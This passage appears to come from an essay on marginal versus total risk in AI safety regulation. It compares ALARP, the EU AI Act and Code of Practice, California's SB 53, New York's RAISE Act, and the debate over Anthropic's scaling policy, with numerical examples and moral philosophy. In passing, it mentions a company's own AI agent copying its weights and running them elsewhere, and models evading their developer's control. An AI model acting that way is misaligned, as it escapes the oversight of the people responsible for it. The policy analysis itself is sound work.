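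Alaga and Chen (2025) found in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that developers often leave their baseline unclear. They want developers to state it explicitly, so that no one mistakes a low risk figure measured against existing models for evidence that the technology is safe. They also warn that the combined risk can keep growing under a post-AI baseline, a warning that applies directly to Microsoft's wording.

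It is also hard to measure help relative to a fixed date such as 2021. A tester can give one group the model and another group only the internet, but search engines now return AI-written answers, and many volunteers have learned some of what they know from chatbots. The comparison group therefore has had help from AI that people lacked in 2021, and the result depends more on assumptions as that date recedes. A developer could misuse this by letting current AI tools into the comparison group while still calling the baseline "2021", which would make its new model look less helpful than it is.

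### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Systemic risk is different from both HSE's "societal risk" and total risk.

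"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may no longer qualify, even though its capabilities have not changed. This baseline helps determine which models the strictest rules cover, but it does not require a provider to subtract the harm that rivals would have caused.

Article 55 requires the provider of a covered model to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from developing, selling or using such models. The phrase "stem from" is closer to HSE's language about the risks that a duty holder creates than to the finance director's. An attack carried out with A stems from the use of A, even if the attacker could have used B. But the Act does not state this explicitly, and a provider could argue that a risk which would exist anyway is not "specific" to its model's capabilities.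 One reply is that the definition refers to general-purpose models in the plural, so a risk that several of them create together is still specific to them as a class.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories decide whether the systemic risks stemming from a model are acceptable, and proceed only if they are. The Code lets signatories refer to other models in two different ways.

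One provision of the Code lets a signatory do less evaluation work on a new model if it can show that, for a given systemic risk, the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The signatory must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. It must also know enough about that model's design, capabilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The Code assumes that signatories know enough about their own models. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin, and the signatory must not foresee materially different ways it could cause harm.

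This resembles GAMAB, the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as one already in service. The reference must be a model whose risk somebody has good reason to accept, so a rival's poorly protected model cannot serve as the reference. A rival's closed model would usually fail the visibility requirement as well. A successful comparison reduces the testing required but not the safeguards.

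The other provision does relax safeguards because of what others have released. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This applies the total-risk reading to theft, because guarding a model's weights achieves little when a thief could get better ones for free.

The exemption is narrower than the company clauses in one respect. It applies only if the developer's model is *inferior* to the open one, so a developer whose model equals an open model must still protect its own. Because open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, a new frontier model would normally remain protected for at least that long.

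It is also broader because a signatory would have to decide which capabilities count. A model can trail an open rival in general capability but lead it in biology. The reasoning applies only to theft, and does not cover a company's own agent copying its weights and running them elsewhere, which weak security might make easier.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain serious acts without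 meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A model can contribute materially to a disaster that could also have happened without it. Suppose an attacker uses model A to make a weapon but could have used model B instead. The ordinary meaning of the words suggests that A contributed and B did not. The definition therefore fits risk through the model better than it fits marginal risk.

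An exclusion in the statute supports the same reading. A catastrophic risk does not include a risk from information that the model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is roughly one that a developer has trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so the term covers every frontier model and many smaller ones.

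A's answer therefore falls outside the definition if a university library holds the same instructions, but not if the only other source is its rival B, even when B is free and well known. In effect, the legislature chose a pre-AI baseline for information. The exclusion would not cover a cyberattack that the model carries out itself, because that is conduct, not information.

The definition determines which risks a developer has to address, but not how far it must reduce them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. It does not require them to reduce those risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company could include a clause like OpenAI's in its framework and comply with the statute by following the clause's conditions. If it materially changed the framework after a rival's release,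 it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

This can leave one company with several definitions of the same danger. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not in any statutory sense, and that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The company could therefore use marginal risk under its own policy while the Californian definition still required it to treat the model's answers as a catastrophic risk.

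New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's frontier model had "caused or materially enabled". It also covered harm that a third party chooses to inflict, which English courts have not yet had to consider under section 3 in a case about AI. Harm inflicted by a human attacker would count as the result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

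The text does not specify how to interpret the last requirement. The finance director could have argued that a filter on A would not have prevented the harm, because the attacker would have turned to B. The engineers could have replied that the filter would have prevented the specific harm that A enabled, and that an attack through B would have been a different event.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it along the lines of California's law. That moved New York from a definition with an express test of whether the developer could have prevented the harm towards one in which the developer's material contribution matters.

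## The arguments for each reading and their objections

Neither the AI laws nor the company policies apply ALARP, so they leave open which quantity an ALARP judgment ought to count.

### The total-risk argument

The finance director's argument has three premises:

- Safety duties exist to prevent harm.
- If everyone a safeguard blocks switches to a rival and does the same damage there, the safeguard prevents no harm.
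- Any cost that prevents no harm is grossly disproportionate.

If all three are true, the developer may leave the safeguard out. A company that stopped paying £300 million a year for a useless filter could spend the money on something that does prevent harm, such as early detection of outbreaks. But ALARP does not oblige it to, and the public gains nothing if the money goes to shareholders.

The third premise is hard to dispute. The second may be nearly true for some kinds of misuse, but a developer would struggle to prove it.

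The disagreement is over the first premise, which could mean that each precaution must prevent harm by itself, or that safety duties must prevent harm when everybody obeys them. British law, for example, makes it an offence to sell most knives to anyone under 18. Refusing a boy of 15 may only send him to the shop next door, but a shopkeeper cannot defend a sale by saying that the neighbour would have made it. If every shop refuses, the boy cannot buy a knife. The comparison is imperfect because Parliament banned those sales outright, whereas ALARP makes the duty holder weigh the benefit of each measure against its cost.

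### The careful developer who falls behind

Anthropic argues that a careful developer who falls behind leaves careless ones to set the pace. Unlike the finance director's argument, this one doesn't depend on a rival having already released an equally dangerous model. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first, even if the added risk is not small.

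The argument is most persuasive for safeguards that one company cannot provide alone. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had introduced its protections against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost, but that the measures its old policy required for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that said security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

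Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He sees no plausible way to achieve the required security that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting model use so tightly that the effect would be similar.

A pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded others to act. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because of what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that risks are low but cannot yet convince others that they are high. Anthropic strengthened its biological protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects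 that a company that paused in this position would look alarmist and help its competitors to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks that a proposal to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead.

He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but he objects to promising one in advance, when nobody can specify the right conditions. He also thinks the old promise put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop. He does not believe the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but says he felt the pressure.

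None of this justifies dropping a filter that puts little burden on the developer. Karnofsky counts the filters against biological misuse as a partial success of the old policy, although he is unsure that they were worth all the effort. His argument is about measures so burdensome that the developer would lose its place at the frontier. The gross disproportion test may already exempt the developer from some of these, though perhaps not when the possible harm is a pandemic.

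Even for very costly measures, following the argument means accepting a present risk in return for a predicted benefit. In the example with 60 flexible attackers, suppose B has no safeguard. If A's developer keeps its own safeguard, total risk is 0.82 attacks a year. If it drops the safeguard to keep up with the frontier, total risk immediately rises to 1.00. In return, it hopes to gain enough influence to get both models safeguarded, which would cut total risk to 0.10. To break even, it needs at least a 20% chance of success, because 20% of the 0.90 reduction is 0.18. If it would have had a 10% chance of persuading everyone while keeping its safeguard, the break-even chance rises to 28%. Both percentages leave out the extra attacks that would happen while it is still trying.

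Nobody knows whether the true chance is 5% or 50%, and the company making the estimate profits from a high one. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in the company through her. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found it astonishing that people had discussed the change at such length without raising conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a good reason to have somebody independent check the prediction, though it does not make the prediction wrong, and Karnofsky says he does not value business goals for their own sake. Anthropic promises a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

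The company can also influence the conditions it cites. In its March 2026 review of version 3, GovAI agreed that the collective action problem was real, but argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have supported regulation more vigorously. thezvi worries that the conduct of "the other guys" will become a universal excuse for going ahead, and has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time when doing so seriously hurts the company.

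This argument also has no clear place in an ALARP calculation. HSE lets a duty holder count only the costs it bears itself. Losing the benefit of a careful company's influence would be a loss to the public, so a developer could not simply add it to the cost of a filter, though a government might reasonably consider it when deciding how to regulate the industry.

### The own-undertaking argument

The engineers start from how the law divides responsibility. Each employer has a duty to control the exposure that its own undertaking creates. B's developer has the same duty for B, so B's developer must justify the attacks that B makes possible. If each developer could deduct the harm that the other would have allowed anyway, both duties could lapse while the attacks continued. This happens in the two-developer example when the models are perfect substitutes.

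The last step is weaker when substitution is imperfect. For example, with 60 flexible attackers and a disproportion factor of 2, the total-risk reading still requires both safeguards. The argument also assumes that somebody will hold B's developer to its duty. If that developer is abroad and beyond regulators' reach, it is possible that nobody will be held responsible for those attacks. But that gap in enforcement is a poor reason to stop enforcing the law against A's developer.

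Karnofsky says that today's race is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly although both would do better by cooperating. He argues that some companies close to the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains from the other's restraint, so that alone does not distinguish the two situations. They would differ if those companies preferred racing even to a pause that everyone joined. The companies might prefer this because much of the harm would fall on the public and not on them. In that case, one company's good example would not be enough, and the argument for a legal duty on each company would be stronger.

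The LessWrong post that attacks marginal risk gives an example about laboratories that experiment with dangerous viruses. Suppose your laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month, and you then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. The author thinks it is obvious that the other laboratory's carelessness does not make your conduct acceptable.

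That seems right, but the total-risk reading gives the same answer. If the risks are independent, each laboratory has an 11.4% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and the two together have a 21.4% chance. Fixing either laboratory therefore lowers the total risk by 10 percentage points, since leaks are accidents and preventing them at one laboratory does not make them more likely at the other.

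The example separates the two readings only if a buyer can switch laboratories. Suppose that both laboratories sell virus samples without checking who is buying. If one started checking and refused a terrorist, the terrorist could buy from the other. Many people would still expect each laboratory to check its customers, but they would have to explain what the check achieves.

GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. This example, like the original laboratory one, is about accidents. GovAI also notes that biosecurity specialists do sometimes take other laboratories into account, because the added risk from one more may seem fairly low if several already work with a virus. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated, and the reasoning concerns whether another may start work, not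 whether it may have weaker containment.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The difficult case for the engineers is a filter that costs £300 million a year when every misuser will switch to another developer's model. Paying for it seems a futile sacrifice. Philosophers have discussed the general problem for decades without agreeing.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses people who defend harmful work by saying that somebody else would do it if they refused. His best-known example concerns the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit stole one bowl, each would plainly harm one villager. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. The whole village goes without lunch, but every bandit claims to have done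 no harm because no villager could notice the loss of one bean.

Glover counts each bandit's fraction of the harm, even though nobody could perceive it. This is a good reply to a developer who says that 0.18 attacks a year is too little to worry about. It does not refute the finance director when the models are perfect substitutes, because A prevents no attacks by installing the filter alone, whereas a single bandit who stays at home saves the villagers a hundred beans in total.

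Glover is less helpful to the engineers on the excuse that somebody else will do it. He did not think people must always refuse to take part in something bad when their refusal would change nothing, but he insisted on counting the side effects of taking part, including its influence on what others do.

Derek Parfit gives them more help in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, but Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If A and B are perfect substitutes, their two developers are that group, because safeguards on both models would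 prevent 0.90 attacks a year.

Parfit is more cautious about people who can only *help* others by acting together. He says that each ought to act if, among other conditions, each believes that enough of the others will. A's developer may have good reason to think that B's developer will do nothing. So how far Parfit supports the engineers depends on whether releasing an unguarded model counts as harming people or as failing to protect them. The wording of section 3 favours the first description, since it forbids an employer to expose people to risk.

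Frank Jackson rejected Parfit's solution in *Which Effects?* (1997). He accepted that the two gunmen act wrongly as a pair, but denied that this makes each shot wrong because of its effects. Someone who agrees with Jackson could say that the two developers together do wrong by leaving both models open, but that A's developer has no results-based reason to install a filter alone. On this view, the remedy would be a rule that binds both developers.

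Given these arguments, the finance director's position is defensible if every misuser is certain to switch and the filter has no other effect. The second condition is doubtful. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Karnofsky says that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. The filter could therefore help bring about a rule that prevents attacks later, even if it stops none this year.

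Suppose installing A's filter raises the chance that B's developer will install one too. Together, the two filters would prevent £900 million of harm a year. Counting only A's own cost, its filter is worth the £300 million if it raises that chance by about 33 percentage points. With a disproportion factor of 3, an increase of about 11 percentage points is enough for ALARP to require it. This too is a prediction about influence, so the engineers need evidence for it, just as Anthropic needs evidence for its own. The spread of similar filters is some evidence, though the companies that adopted them may have had other reasons.

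### A safer model that takes half of a rival's users

The own-undertaking reading has more trouble with a new model that makes people safer. Suppose a rival's million users suffer 10 serious accidents a year. A developer releases a safer model, with 4 accidents a year per million users, and half of the rival's users switch to it. Those 500,000 users now suffer 2 accidents a year and the rival's remaining users suffer 5, so the total falls from 10 to 7.

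The new developer's own risk has risen from 0 to 2, although its release prevented three accidents. A regulator who looked only at the developer's own risk would think it had done better before it entered the market. If the developer withdrew the model, its own risk would fall by 2, but total societal risk would rise by 3.

ALARP would not normally require the withdrawal, because the developer could argue that losing its business was a grossly disproportionate cost. But it would be strange if the developer needed a large profit to justify keeping a safer product on sale. Anyone who adopts the own-undertaking reading therefore needs some way to account for the fact that a measure can make the public less safe.

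The table adds two measures the developer might consider. Better answers would halve its accident rate without losing any users. A strict filter would cut the rate from 4 to 3 per million, but 200,000 users would find it so irritating that they would return to the rival.

| Accidents a year | New developer | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After the release | 2 | 5 | 7 |
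| With better answers | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| With the strict filter | 0.9 | 7 | 7.9 |

On both readings, the better answers reduce risk by one accident a year. On the total-risk reading, the developer cannot justify stopping by pointing to the three people it has already saved. ALARP is a test of what the next measure would achieve from the present situation, which already reflects the three accidents that the release prevented.

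The strict filter prevents 1.1 accidents in the developer's own undertaking but increases total accidents by 0.9, so the two readings lead to different conclusions about whether to use it. The total-risk reading is clearly better here, as it was for the railway whose safety measure sent passengers onto the roads.

The engineers could accept that a developer need not adopt a measure if it can prove that the measure would increase total harm. This limited exception would excuse a developer from adopting the strict filter, but not from adopting a misuse filter merely because all the misusers would switch, since total harm would then stay the same. A critic could reply that if total harm matters when a measure would raise it, it should also matter when a measure would not lower it. The engineers' best answer is that the limited exception protects people from a duty that would hurt them, whereas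 a wider one would let two developers each cite the other indefinitely as a reason not to act.

The developer would also have to prove that its model lowers total risk. If the model attracted another 750,000 people who had never used AI, and who would otherwise have had no such accidents, they would have 3 accidents a year between them. The total would return to 10, even though the model was still safer than the rival's.

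### The race to the bottom and the boiling frog

GovAI thinks that even if a company could measure marginal risk perfectly, comparing itself with competitors could erode safety standards. In a "race to the bottom", the least responsible developer sets the standard, and one developer's defection leads many others to lower their safeguards. The other danger is the "boiling frog", in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed.

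Suppose ten interchangeable models all have safeguards that stop every misuser, and one developer removes its own. All 100 would-be attackers can now use the open model, so total risk rises from 0.10 to 1.00. If the other nine developers then remove their safeguards, total risk stays at 1.00, so on the total-risk reading they have done no harm. But before they acted, a regulator could have returned total risk to 0.10 by making one company put its safeguard back. Now all ten must do so, and the first nine to comply will not reduce total risk. The total-risk reading leaves out this loss because it measures each safeguard only by its effect given what the other developers are currently doing.

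Companies can reply that their policies permit them to lower safeguards but do not force them to. GovAI itself says that a good safety record can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect its reputation after an incident, and that weakening safeguards may increase its legal liability. These commercial incentives may not be enough to keep safeguards in place when a product is losing customers to a less restrictive rival.

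Karnofsky replies that refusing to admit the effect of competition would not remove it. He does not believe that any frontier company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so he would rather companies say so early than abandon a promise at the last moment. GovAI first viewed Anthropic's change negatively but came to a similar view, deciding that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep. It noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards, but still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

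The main reply to the boiling-frog objection is that a gradual increase in risk is easier to see when a company regularly reports its absolute risk. In a TIME interview that thezvi quotes, Chris Painter of METR welcomed Anthropic's reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect after the company moved away from clear thresholds. Anthropic answers that its thresholds had not provided a clear alarm either, because some models approached them and its tests could not establish whether they had crossed. That is a fair criticism of the old thresholds, but reporting risk does not stop it from growing. Somebody still has to decide how much total risk is too much and be able to act when it reaches that level.

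### Positions between the two readings

One compromise would base each developer's duty on the risk through its own model and have the developer report to a regulator on total risk. Radiation protection divides the work similarly. The regulator could collect confidential information about every company's safeguards, which the companies cannot easily get from one another. But it would need figures it could add up, so reports of marginal risk alone would not be enough.

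A's developer might still have to pay for a filter that prevents no attacks while B remains open. But the regulator could see this and act against B if it had authority over B's developer.

A fixed-date baseline would make each company compare its model with the world of, say, 2023. A rival's release would never lower the developer's risk figure, which directly addresses the boiling frog problem. In the earlier example, A adds 0.68 attacks a year to the 2023 level, and the figure remains 0.68 after B arrives and takes 30 of A's 80 misusers. But this figure overstates what a safeguard on A would now prevent, because A's 50 remaining misusers account for only 0.425 attacks a year. If B's developer also reported 0.68, the two figures would add up to 1.36, although the models together add only 0.85.

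The fixed date also becomes less relevant with time. By 2035, hospitals and software companies may be able to defeat attacks that would have succeeded in 2023, and new kinds of attack may have appeared.

A third possibility is OpenAI's condition that a developer's safeguards stay stronger than its rival's. This requires little when the rival has no safeguards. If B stops no misuse, A meets the condition by stopping 1% of misuse.

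Comparing a developer with its most careful rival would instead push standards up. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, and GovAI encourages other companies to copy this promise because it could support a "race to the top". But the promise has no effect unless some company improves its safeguards first.

The remaining option is a common standard, which HSE could recognise as good practice. If every developer had to install the safeguard, misusers would have no unguarded model to switch to, and the two readings would usually agree. Anthropic also thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether each one's case for safety is adequate. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The developer would choose its methods but would have to show that the risks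 were low. He does not think anyone can yet write a detailed list of safeguards for much more capable systems.

A common standard would take time to agree, and ALARP judgments would continue in the meantime. If the standard applied in only one country, such as Britain, developers there could all point to an unguarded foreign model and say that their safeguards achieved nothing, just as A's developer now points to B. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they accept, to avoid a race to the bottom between governments.
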